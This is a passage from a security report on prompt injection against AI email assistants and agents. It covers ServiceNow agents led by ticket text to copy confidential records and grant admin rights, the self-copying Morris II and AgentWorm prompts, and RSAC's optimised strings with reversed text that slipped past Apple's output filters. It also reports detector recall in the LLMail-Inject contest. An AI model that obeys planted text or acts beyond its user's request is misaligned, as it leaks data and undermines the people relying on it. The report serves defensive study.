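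| Copilot Chat, CW1226324 | Labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts | Played no part | Played no part |

Willison's test fits the first two products well. It does not cover Copilot's labelling fault, which involved no attacker and no data leaving the organisation, and which could have occurred without outside email or an internet connection. Nor does it cover Shortwave's defence of a phishing email and its adverts, since neither attack took private data. A component that passes the test is protected against data theft, but may still mislead its user or process mail it should leave alone.

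Willison says companies nearly always fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. That is usually the quickest fix, but the same web form got past Superhuman's defences and then OpenAI's. He is even more doubtful of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

Another approach is to hide untrusted content from the assistant, as Microsoft's optional control over external mail does for Copilot. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested the control, a message from Google about payments stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The control applies to old mail as well as new, so users may suddenly get a different answer to the same question. It also treats mail from a sister company as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 system, even when the two systems are formally linked.

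Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Email*, describes someone whose agent can read email but cannot send it or connect to the internet. The agent writes proposed replies to a plain text file, where HTML cannot hide anything, for its owner to review. Fowler acknowledges that this agent is far less capable than one that answers mail by itself. He particularly worries about the more capable kind because many websites reset passwords by email, so an attacker who controls such an agent could take over the owner's other accounts.

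Read-only access would not be enough without the block on internet connections. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* warns against giving a component more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that this risk ranks third on the organisation's 2026 list. In OWASP's example, an assistant that summarises incoming mail uses an add-on that can also send it, so a hostile email can make the assistant forward private messages to the attacker. OWASP recommends giving the assistant a read-only add-on or read-only permission, or having the user approve each email before it goes out. Any of these would stop the forwarding, but none would have stopped the image attack on Superhuman, which only required the assistant to read mail and display an answer. OWASP lists careless handling of a model's output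 as a separate risk, which a developer who attends only to permissions could easily overlook.

### Permission for one message and one call

Email services already offer permissions that cover much less than a whole mailbox. Google's *Scopes*, a guide for developers of Gmail add-ons, describes one that covers only the open message. When the user clicks a button in the add-on, Google supplies a temporary access token, a piece of data that lets the add-on read that message and no other.

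At the other extreme, an add-on can ask for permission to read, send and permanently delete all of the user's mail. Google's scripting system may request this permission by default, and Google requires developers to replace it with a narrower one before they publish an add-on. Broad permissions remain common because they make assistants more useful. In April 2026 PromptArmor catalogued a connector that links Superhuman Mail to Anthropic's assistant Claude. The connector, which is a different product from the assistant PromptArmor had attacked, gives Claude 19 functions, including searching mail and calendars, sending drafts and moving threads to the bin.

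Google reviews an application more strictly if it wants to read the whole mailbox than if it only wants to send email. That ranking makes sense for each permission alone, since years of correspondence are usually worth more to a thief than the ability to send a message, but Willison's test is about combinations. An add-on that can read one message and send mail has all three abilities in limited form, although neither permission falls into Google's strictest category. Microsoft's *Understanding Outlook add-in permissions* describes four levels for Outlook, each of which includes the ones below it. The only level that covers the whole mailbox also allows changes to it, so an add-in that relies on these levels cannot request permission to search the whole mailbox without also requesting permission to change it.

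Suppose the printing firm's mail client used a token that covered only the open message. The clerk clicks "Summarise" on invoice 4417, and text planted in the email leads the model to search for quotations from the supplier's competitors. The mail server refuses the search because of the token's limit, however persuasive the planted text is and whichever model reads it. In Shortwave, the same limit would have stopped the attack that searched for another email during a summary.

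Google also offers a slightly broader permission that covers the other messages in the open thread. This gives up some of this protection, because the thread might include an exchange between the clerk and a manager that the supplier never saw. The limit also has to apply to anything that persists after the call. Shortwave had withheld web access from its summaries, but a saved memory was enough to bypass that restriction.

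Some requests do need many messages. For a summary of the last hour's mail, the host application could run the search itself and pass the results to the component without giving it permission to search. Older mail would then be safe, but a hostile email could still affect everything else from that hour. The host could also make a separate call for each email and display the summaries in a list, so that text planted in one email would not share a context with any other. This would require more calls to the model and produce a less useful answer, since no call could link two emails about the same order. If the host then asked a model to merge the summaries, anything the hostile email had put into its own summary would share a context with the others.

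## Output from one assistant as input to the next

Merging several summaries into one is a simple example of a common arrangement, in which one AI component's answer becomes part of another's context. For example, the printing firm's mail assistant might summarise the week's invoices, and an accounts assistant might read the summaries to prepare payments. The mail assistant's host can identify invoice 4417 as coming from outside the firm and treat it as untrusted. But the accounts assistant's host receives a few lines from the firm's own software. If text planted in the supplier's email has added an instruction or a false account number to those lines, the addition looks no different from the rest.

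In the formula x = i + r + d, the mail assistant's reply becomes the accounts assistant's d. The accounts assistant does not receive the supplier's address unless a developer has arranged to pass a label of origin with the text. Without it, controls that depend on the address, such as Microsoft's block on external mail, stop working. A classifier may also be less likely to detect a suspicious instruction, because the mail assistant may have reworded it as ordinary business prose.

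*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) maps possible attacks on systems of several agents, including an automated email responder. It separates direct links between one agent's output and another's input from links through short-term or long-term memory. An attack through long-term memory, such as Shortwave's, may take effect much later. The attacker needs no access to any of these links. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, a compromised agent relays the planted text through its normal output.

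Models may also be more likely to follow an instruction from another agent than one in a document. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried to make each one install malware. Seventeen complied when the command was in the user's prompt, and 15 when it was in a retrieved document. All 18 complied when another agent passed the command on, including models that had refused the same command from the other sources. These figures count models, not attempts, so they don't show how often a given model would comply, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. But they suggest that an instruction can become more effective once one agent has passed it to another.

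### PromptSpy, a simulated email pipeline

Forcepoint, the company behind the Outlook add-in test, simulated this problem for email. Kumar describes six agents in *PromptSpy*, four that compose an email and two that process it after delivery.

| Agent | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Nothing from another agent | A sender's name, role, organisation and tone |
| Profiling | Available information about the recipient | A profile with department, location and interests |
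| Pretext | The persona and the profile | A reason to write, such as a conference |
| Content generation | The chosen reason | The visible email |
| Email assistant | The delivered email, with any hidden text | A summary, a priority, action items or a draft reply |
| Conversation | The email assistant's results | Summaries, answers and further replies |

Kumar gives each agent a task but specifies no permissions. The simulator only imitates delivery and doesn't execute arbitrary instructions, so the demonstration cannot show what an attacker could do with an agent's access to files or mail.

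In the demonstration, the planted text arrives in an email, hidden in the HTML, in metadata or behind fake system markers. The recipient sees an ordinary conference invitation. The email assistant reads the whole message and passes its results to the conversation agent, so the text's influence passes from one AI component to a second. Kumar proposes extending the simulation to stored memory.

PromptSpy compares a protected mode, in which the conversation agent uses only validated content, with an unprotected mode that lets the extra material through. In Kumar's written example, both modes give the same summary, a conference registration reminder, but the unprotected mode adds a notice that additional context influenced the processing. Kumar does not report a success rate, the number of runs or the model used, and calls the example a concept, "not a full-fledged attack scenario".

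Forcepoint's *Policy Won't Stop an Agent That Trusts the Wrong Input* has since described PromptSpy more boldly, as a "working exploit", and Gibney cites it as a demonstration that multi-agent email pipelines can be manipulated. Kumar's own description is more accurate. PromptSpy is useful for showing where an attack could travel, but Gibney's measured test of a single misled summariser is better evidence that hidden text can take effect at all. Neither measures how often an instruction survives the handover to a second agent.

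### Now Assist, where one agent can call in another

A test on a commercial product gives firmer evidence about the handover. ServiceNow sells companies software for managing help-desk tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another. When an agent cannot finish a task alone, a component called the orchestrator looks for another that can. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that someone outside the conversation could exploit this feature by putting text in a ticket.

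The researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to plant instructions in a ticket's description. When the administrator asked the summarising agent to deal with the ticket, it called the record-keeping agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the system.

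By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, so both agents in this attack had the administrator's rights. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is therefore slightly misleading when it describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. The summarising agent lacked a tool for changing records, so it used the other agent's. Limiting an agent's tools therefore gives little protection if it can use other agents' tools.

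The attack depended on several default settings. The standard model supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each new agent was discoverable by the others. AppOmni says users often do not realise that their agents share a team. The attack also required tools that ran without human approval, a setting that an organisation can change for each tool. A separate ServiceNow setting, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

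AppOmni found no coding error to patch. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's answer is a fair defence of the agents' cooperation, but the company's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test and did not stop the attack. Better documentation also leaves the defaults unchanged for customers who never read it.

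AppOmni recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send email, and putting agents into small teams that each do one job. Both measures limit what a successful injection can do, provided that administrators do not approve requests automatically. The company also recommends monitoring agents' behaviour. It announced a product to do this on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025), so it benefits from concern about the problem.

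### Morris II, text that copies itself

In Costello's attack, the instructions did their work within one organisation's system. Text can also spread from one user's assistant to another's. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated this in a laboratory with Morris II, which they named after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Such self-copying programs are called worms. Morris II consists of a passage of text, w, that leads a model to do something harmful and also to reproduce the passage:

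G(a + w + b) → c + w + h + e

The model's context contains the attacker's instructions alongside other text. Its reply contains ordinary text, a harmful addition such as private details from other emails, and a copy of the instructions. The next assistant to process the reply therefore receives the same instructions.

The original study tested two ways for an infected email to spread. In one, the email sat in the recipient's stored mail until the assistant retrieved it while writing to somebody else. In the other, the model's output determined the application's next step, so the planted text could make the application forward the message at once. The researchers ran both tests on virtual machines, using their own emails.

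In a later version, Cohen and colleagues concentrated on retrieval and set out four conditions for spread:

- The application accepts incoming content.
- It automatically adds that content to the store it searches.
- It can exchange messages with other people's copies of the application.
- It uses retrieved content to write those messages.

A person still had to ask for a draft and send it. The copied passage and the private details would be visible in that draft, although the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could hide the passage but not the details. The stolen data also went to the next recipient rather than to the attacker, because the passage could not change the address on the email.

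To measure the spread, the researchers built 20 employee mailboxes of 100 emails each from the published emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. They added the infected email to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, write 3,000 messages, which were replies, expanded drafts or new emails written from a subject line alone. With 20 emails in the context, the assistant retrieved the passage, copied it and included private data in about one in five replies or expanded drafts. The rate was lower for new emails because the assistant retrieved the infected email less often.

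How often the assistant retrieved the infected email depended heavily on what the email was about. The main tests used a version that opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron. In a separate comparison, in which the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved that version 77.1% of the time but a version that opened with general greetings only 19.5% of the time. An attacker who knows the target organisation therefore has a considerable advantage.

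The researchers also passed the text through chains of 20 mailboxes. More than 90% of copies still worked up to the eleventh hop, but only 40 to 80% did by the twentieth, depending on how many emails were in the context. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the text almost perfectly throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64%. These figures assume that every assistant retrieved the infected email, so they overstate how far the text would travel.

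### The detector and later tests

A worm that copies itself makes the model's output resemble its input, and Cohen and colleagues based a detector on this. The detector compares the reply with each email in the context and warns the user if the overlap is too great. In their test, it caught every infected reply and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones. But half of the test replies were infected. If only one in 10,000 were, the same error rate would produce about 150 false alarms for each correct one.

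The detector did worse on emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. The chance that it would rate a random infected reply as more suspicious than a random clean one was between 79 and 97%, depending on which measures of overlap it used. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who deliberately varies the wording. Because it detects only copying, it would probably miss an attack like Costello's, which can work without reproducing its instructions.

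The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), reports a false alarm rate of 1.7% and a delay of under 40 milliseconds. It estimates that each infected client would infect 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one success in five, infecting 20 others would take about 100 assistant-written emails, each to a new person with a vulnerable assistant. The researchers' published materials include a complete demonstration on Google's Gemini for Workspace, so the work is no longer limited to an assistant they wrote themselves.

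*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the attack still worked when repeated with Falcon3, a newer open model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that instead spreads between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, criticise Morris II for being tested in "toy sandboxes" under strong assumptions about the email application. They tested their own worm in a private network on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a widely used program for running personal agents. The worm wrote itself into a settings file that the agent loads at the start of every session, so it did not depend on retrieval. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, and the worm spread up to five hops. When it travelled as text that each model had to rewrite, the copies gradually lost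 their meaning. OpenClaw's optional sandbox stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined used it.

The criticism is reasonable for the 2024 experiments, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues exaggerate when they describe earlier worms as limited to a single hop, since Cohen and colleagues had simulated 20 hops.

### Calculating how far an instruction travels

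If each hop passes on an instruction with probability p, and the hops are independent, the instruction survives n hops with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.9, it survives two hops 81% of the time, five hops 59% and twenty hops 12%. With p = 0.2, roughly the rate in the Enron test, it survives two hops 4% of the time and five hops 0.03%.

An attacker may need only a short chain, even though long ones look safe. Costello's attack required the summarising agent to accept the instruction and the record-keeping agent to carry it out. If each step worked half the time, one ticket would succeed 25% of the time. An attacker who submitted ten tickets would have a 94% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

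Real hops are not independent. The Enron chains lost few copies at first and many later. If p had been constant, survival above 90% at the eleventh hop would have implied at least 83% at the twentieth, but the researchers measured 40 to 80%. They attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output. But randomness alone would cause a steady loss, so small changes more likely accumulated until the text stopped working, as happened in AgentWorm.

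Other dependencies help the attacker. A stranger's email may face a strict filter at the first hop, while the next assistant receives the text from a colleague and checks it less carefully. Assistants in the same company also often use the same model and safeguards, so wording that gets past one will probably get past the others. The chance of passing every hop is therefore the chance of passing the first, multiplied by the chance of passing the second given success at the first, and so on. Those conditional chances can be much higher or lower than the average p.

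Branching changes the result more. If each infected assistant writes to b new recipients, the expected number of infected assistants at the nth hop is

(b × p)ⁿ

If the attack has a 20% chance of succeeding with each recipient (p = 0.2) and each compromised assistant writes to ten recipients (b = 10), then b × p is 2 and the expected number compromised after five hops is 32, although any single five-hop chain has only a 0.03% chance of surviving. There is also an 11% chance that the attack fails with all ten recipients at the first hop. With three recipients, b × p is 0.6 and the spread dies out.

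Shared weaknesses make these outcomes more extreme. Suppose a passage has a 20% chance of working on every assistant and otherwise works on none. The average p is still 0.2, but a single chain now survives five hops 20% of the time. With ten recipients per assistant, the expected number of infected assistants at the fifth hop rises from 32 to 20,000, even though four attacks in five infect none. An actual outbreak would slow down sooner, because colleagues write to many of the same people and some recipients have no such assistant.

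The value of b × p can also miss infections that pass between different kinds of agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example with two kinds. Neither could sustain an outbreak alone, since each infected agent infects fewer than one other of its own kind on average. But each kind also infects the other, which raises the overall growth factor to 1.092. An organisation that tested its email assistants and its ticket agents separately could therefore wrongly conclude that neither posed a risk of spread. In the example, isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381, so 100 infections lead to about 38 in the next round and about 15 in the one after.

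## On-device models shared by many applications

Copilot and similar assistants send text to models on remote servers. Browsers and operating systems now also offer smaller models that run on the user's device and that any permitted website or app can call. If the printing firm's mail client used one, the clerk's phone could summarise invoice 4417 without sending the email anywhere, and a game on the same phone could call the same model.

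The platform then has to keep the clerk's email away from the game. But keeping applications apart does not separate the supplier's text from the instructions within the mail client's own call, where both are still in the same context.

### Three platforms compared

Chrome and Android both use Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Chrome offers it to websites through two main interfaces. With the Summarizer interface, the site supplies a text and chooses a style and length, and the browser writes the request to the model. With the Prompt interface, the site writes the whole request, including the system prompt, which holds the site's standing instructions to the model.

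According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), browser extensions, the page a user is visiting and frames in that page that share its origin (roughly, the same website) can call the on-device model. A frame from another origin, such as an embedded advert, needs the page's permission, but a script that the page loads from an advertiser needs none, because browsers treat it as part of the page.

Apple's Foundation Models framework gives apps on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs access to Apple's model. The developer writes the instructions and supplies any tools. On Android, apps reach Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore. For set tasks such as summarising, Google supplies the prompt, as InfoQ's *Google Brings Gemini Nano to ML Kit with New On-Device GenAI APIs* (2025) describes. Developers can also write their own prompts through the interface described in Google's *ML Kit's Prompt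 API*. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes agents that call tools.

| | Chrome | Apple | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may call | Pages, same-origin frames, frames with permission, extensions | Apps on supported devices | The app in the foreground, on supported devices |
| Who writes the instructions | The browser for Summarizer; the caller for Prompt | The app's developer | Google for set tasks; otherwise the app's developer |
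| Isolation between callers | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, each with its own context | Each request handled alone, from one app at a time |
| What the model can reach unaided | No local user data | Nothing beyond the text and tools the app supplies | No direct internet access |
| What the platform retains | Nothing that a model could consult later | A transcript within the session; Apple's guide to instructions gives no wider rule | No text; usage metrics go to Google |

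The promises about retention differ in scope. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) says that AICore keeps no record of a request's input or output. However, Google's *Terms & Privacy* says that the software connecting apps to AICore sends Google metrics on performance and use. Chrome's rule comes from *Writing Assistance APIs*, a community group's draft specification for Summarizer and two related interfaces, edited by Denicola. It is not an official web standard. The draft forbids training on user input or storing it where a model could consult it later, but it does not clearly rule out ordinary logs. These promises also do not bind the calling app, which can keep or transmit both the text and the answer.

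Android can also protect text from the app that uses the model's output. In Zhang and Couque's example, a keyboard suggests replies to messages. Isolated system code reads the conversation and calls Gemini Nano, so the keyboard doesn't need direct access to the messages. The keyboard receives much less information this way, although a suggested reply can reveal something about the message it answers.

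Information can also leak between separate sessions. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written for the browser's developers, warn that side channels will probably leak some information about earlier inputs. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as how long an answer takes.

### Instructions, prompts and untrusted text

Apple's framework has separate types for instructions and prompts. Instructions come from the developer and define the model's role. A prompt can contain text from the developer, the app's user or an outside source, according to Apple's *Prompt*. Apple's *Instructions* tells developers to keep untrusted content out of the instructions, because the model is "typically trained to obey instructions over any commands it receives in prompts".

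The word "typically" matters because the model receives everything in one context window, and the separation, like a role label, is only a learned preference. The separation also divides the input into two parts, whereas the formula x = i + r + d has three. For a "Summarise" button, a developer can put the fixed request in the instructions and leave only the email in the prompt. But if the clerk can type questions, the prompt contains both the clerk's words and the supplier's.

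Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, shows how to look for these risks in an invented social network for tea drinkers. The app's agent reads the user's calendar and friends' posts, then organises a party. The speakers first identify text that outsiders could have written, such as calendar invitations, and then consider what each tool could do if an attacker controlled it. Ordering tea could cost the user money. Even a brewing timer carries some risk if it accepts a label, because an attacker could use planted text to have instructions stored in the label for a later attack. Another tool publishes a post and returns other people's posts, so it sends data out and brings untrusted content in.

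The talk recommends starting with protections that do not depend on the model's judgement. A developer can remove personal details before the model receives them, or add code that runs before every tool call and asks the user to confirm a purchase. If the user declines, the tool does not run, whatever the model wrote. Apple also suggests marking untrusted text but describes this as probabilistic. Removal and marking normally last for only one run of the model, so the code must reapply them each time. The confirmation step covers only tool calls, and a false amount in a summary involves none, so the clerk would receive the summary without any warning.

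W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025) records a disagreement between reviewers and Chrome's developers about whether prompt injection was a concern for a proposed web feature. The TAG, which reviews such proposals, objected in August 2025 that this one did not clearly address injection. Denicola, one of the Chrome developers, replied that injection was "not a concern here" because the developer supplies the prompts and other web content cannot enter the developer's session. He also showed that the review contained inaccuracies, including quotations that did not appear in the proposal. The TAG apologised the next day, withdrew its conclusion and promised a new review.

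The review was careless, but the objection about injection was sound. Denicola is right that a hostile site cannot insert text into another site's session, but developers will insert outside text themselves. Google suggests using the Prompt interface to answer questions about web pages or extract event details from them, and anyone may have written those pages. Under Chromium's guidelines, which contradict Denicola's position, Chrome's developers should assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and should not use models to make data safe.

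The later text of *Writing Assistance APIs* addresses part of the problem. Websites can supply background information for a rewriting task, and a browser violates the specification if it treats that information as instructions that lead the model away from rewriting. The rule defines the required result but not how to achieve it, and no current training method guarantees it.

### What a model's availability reveals

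Before using a built-in AI feature, a website can check whether it is unavailable, downloadable, downloading or available. According to Google's *Writer API*, Chrome downloads the model the first time any website uses one of the built-in AI interfaces. A new site that gets the answer "available" can therefore infer that the user has probably used such a feature elsewhere. Sites can combine small facts like this into a *fingerprint*, which lets them recognise a browser without cookies.

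The four possible answers carry up to two bits of information, enough to sort browsers into four groups. The specification estimates that this would rise to about 6.6 bits, or roughly 97 groups, if a browser downloaded a separate add-on for each kind of summary. That estimate is probably too low. It matches four answers multiplied by 24 combinations of summary type, format and length, but a site could ask about every combination, and each answer could add information.

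The specification suggests that browsers report "downloadable" until a site starts using the model, even if it is already downloaded. If a download is needed, the user must first interact with the page, and the download changes the status the site was trying to read. Browsers should keep downloading after a site cancels, and should not let sites force old models off the disk. Otherwise a site could switch the status back and forth and read it repeatedly.

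A downloaded translator for a minority language may suggest the user's background. A browser can make it harder for a site to tell that the translator is already installed by simulating a download for two or three seconds. The site might still detect the simulation by checking whether its own network traffic slows down, as it would during a real download.

These measures don't stop a site from seeing when the browser reports a model as "unavailable". DataDome's *How Chrome's New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* notes that the features work only on high-end hardware. Chrome requires either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or at least 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. A site can therefore learn roughly what class of computer a visitor has, even if the browser disguises every download. DataDome sells bot-detection software, so it can use such signals and also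 has a reason to warn about them.

The specification also withholds the model's version and exact download size, although a site could infer the version from how the model answers test questions. Android lets apps read the version's name directly, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. The name probably reveals little more about the phone, because an installed app can already read its make and model.

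### How one caller can use up a shared model

Running a language model takes a lot of memory and processing power, so browsers usually load one copy for all pages. A background tab could call the model in a loop and delay responses to the tab in use, or a page could occupy the graphics processor with a series of very long inputs. The specification directs browsers to prevent this and suggests queues, rate limits and priority for the page in use, but requires no particular method.

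Android has firmer rules. AICore limits how many requests each app can make in a short period and can also cap battery use over a longer period, such as a day. Only the app in the foreground may use the model.

The W3C TAG also raised the possibility that a site could secretly use its visitors' computers to answer other people's prompts, much as some sites once used them to mine cryptocurrency. Denicola pointed to the specification's rules on shared resources, but those rules mainly protect pages from one another, and a single foreground page could do this work without slowing any other. A battery quota like Android's would at least limit such use.

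### RSAC's attack on Apple's model

Apple's framework screens the model's input and output for harmful content, according to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*. In an early test in June 2025, CyCraft's *A First Look* found that the model and its filters blocked most attacks but let a few outputs through.

*Rotten Apples*, from RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, describes a more successful attack. The researchers assumed that an app uses Apple's model to process emails, web pages or PDFs, and that an attacker has written part of that content. They used a Neural Exec, a string found by optimisation that looks like gibberish to people. Putting this string around a command makes the model likely to follow that command instead of the developer's task. The string also works in the middle of innocent text, and an attacker can reuse it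 with new commands.

The researchers still had to get the answer past the filters. They had the model write the banned text backwards, after an invisible character that makes the screen display it in the normal order. The filters checked the reversed text, which the user never saw. Gibney's hidden text had exploited a similar mismatch between stored and displayed text.

In each of 100 trials, the researchers randomly combined a developer's task, an offensive sentence and paragraphs from Wikipedia. They counted the attack as successful whenever the offensive sentence appeared. It succeeded in 76 trials, which suggests a true rate between about 67 and 83% for inputs of this kind.

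RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might have reached fitness data or family videos through particular apps. That would depend on what each app lets the model read and do, which the trials did not test. RSAC estimates that 100,000 to more than a million people used apps that could expose the flaw. The estimate is very rough because RSAC extrapolated it from the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

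RSAC reported the attack on 15 October 2025 and had seen no sign of criminals using it. Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC does not describe the changes or give a success rate against the updated systems.

An attacker who wants to falsify an invoice summary would not need the backwards text, because the filters check for harmful content and a wrong amount looks ordinary. The same applies to the Android safety filters that Zhang and Couque describe. Apple's 2026 talk also treats harmful output separately from an outsider's attempt to take over an app.

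A limited search found no published injection attack on Chrome's built-in model or on AICore. This is weak evidence that they are secure, since researchers may have tested them less.

### Whether local processing is safer

Processing the email locally improves privacy because no remote provider receives it, so none can store it or lose it in a breach. Microsoft promises this benefit in *Writing Assistance APIs* for the Edge browser, where all websites share the built-in model.

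But a built-in interface may still send data to the cloud. The web specification allows a browser to send the work to the browser maker's cloud service. Android developers can choose a hybrid interface that automatically uses a larger cloud model when Gemini Nano is unavailable. A firm that has promised a client that it will keep documents on its own devices would need to check for both possibilities.

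Running the model locally does not make it better at separating the supplier's words from the developer's, and it does not prevent data leaks. AICore has no direct internet access, but the mail client that receives its answer does. If the client displays that answer as formatted text and loads remote images, data can leak the same way it did from Superhuman.

A local model may be easier to attack in some respects. Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models given plain text were the most likely to follow instructions planted in web pages, and on-device models have to be small. An attacker can practise on their own phone, where no remote provider sees the failed attempts. Fixes can also take longer to reach people. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, while Apple's protections reached only the devices whose owners installed the update.

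The calling app therefore has to treat a local model's answer as untrusted, and sometimes it can restrict the answer's form. Chrome's Prompt interface lets a website require output in a fixed structure, such as "true" or "false". If the printing firm's mail client accepted only "true" or "false" on whether an email was an invoice, a supplier could still cause a wrong answer, but that answer could not contain a link or a false telephone number. A summary needs free text, so the client should display it without active links or images. Under Chromium's guidelines, the client should also tell the clerk that a model wrote the summary and where the input came from.

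## LLMail-Inject: attacks and defences measured on a simulated email assistant

Accounts of the attacks on Copilot, Superhuman and Shortwave show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works or which defence would have stopped it. Between December 2024 and April 2025, Microsoft and several academic partners ran a public contest that recorded every attempt. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and the resulting dataset. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct emails.

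### How the contest worked

The organisers built a simulated email assistant with a single tool, which sent email. A simulated user gave the assistant a fixed request. Each participant played an outsider who could add one email to the user's mailbox, and tried to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. A submission succeeded only if the email reached the model's context, no detector flagged it, and the model called the tool with the right recipient and text. The tool call itself counted as success, so the user had no chance to refuse it.

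| Level | User's request | Emails in the context | What the attacker's email had to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two most recent emails | Two, with the attacker's last | Send a fixed word to a fixed address |
| 2 | Summarise the ten most recent emails | Ten, with the attacker's in the middle | The same |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project | The ten that a search ranked most relevant | The same, after getting through the search |
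| 4 | Answer a question about a quarterly budget | The ten that a search ranked most relevant | Send out a profit forecast from another email |

The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, or GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had undergone *instruction-hierarchy training*. This training uses examples to teach a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text that arrives through a tool. With four levels, two models and five defence set-ups, the main phase had 40 combinations, and teams could attack any of them as often as they liked.

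Participants had more information than most real attackers have. They knew the user's request and how each defence worked, and after every attempt the website showed them which steps had succeeded. They could not see the model's answer, the developer's instructions or the tool's exact name.

The main phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. The organisers then strengthened the defences and held a second phase from 13 March to 17 April. This phase used only Levels 1 and 2 and drew another 90,916 submissions.

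### Four defences and their combination

*Spotlighting* marks text from outside sources so that the model can recognise it. The contest's version put the emails between delimiters with a random ending, replaced the spaces in the emails with a short random string, and told the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.

The other three defences are detectors, which flag emails as attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is a *classifier*, a model trained on examples to sort text into attacks and harmless messages. It was the only production system in the contest, and Microsoft has not released it. The *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to look for injections.

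TaskTracker examines a model's internal activations instead of the email's wording. It records them before and after the model reads the outside text, and a simple probe like those of Ye and colleagues checks whether the difference looks like a change of task. This requires access to the model's internals, but the model need not be the one that answers the user. The organisers ran TaskTracker on open models from the Phi family.

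In the fifth set-up, an email had to get past all four defences at once.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran every detector on the emails that had made a model call the tool, 25,323 from the main phase and 3,688 from the second. The table gives each detector's *recall*, the share of these attacks it flagged. The last column shows how many of 1,000 ordinary Enron emails each detector flagged by mistake.

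| Detector | Recall, main phase | Recall, second phase | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original and updated | 60.4% and 67.8% | 42.5% and 48.7% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| All of them, if any one flags the email | 99.8% | Not reported | 10.0% |

The text classifier was clearly the weakest defence, and it did even worse against the second phase's attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that many of the attacks read like ordinary work email, which is also how EchoLeak's message got past Copilot's classifiers. One was a chatty note from a supposed colleague who needed a confirmation sent at once and promised pizza and beer in return.

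Part of the gap may, however, come from the settings. The classifier raised no false alarms on the Enron emails, while the judge flagged one in 20. With a lower threshold, the classifier would have caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless messages. The published figures do not show how it would then have compared with the judge.

Combining detectors helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. If the original classifier and the two TaskTrackers missed attacks independently, only 1.1% of attacks would get past all three. In fact, 4.4% did, because an email that one detector missed was more likely to get past the others too. Adding all three to the judge reduced missed attacks from six in 1,000 to two, but doubled false alarms from 50 to 100 in every 1,000 ordinary emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that many false alarms would be unacceptable in a real product without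 further tuning. The judge is also expensive because it runs a second language model on every email.

### Rare successes from persistent teams

In the main phase, about 362,000 of the 371,000 submissions reached the model's context, and about 180,000 of those escaped detection. Of the undetected emails, 7,200 made the model call the tool, and 3,000 of those calls had the right recipient and text, so 0.8% of submissions were complete attacks.

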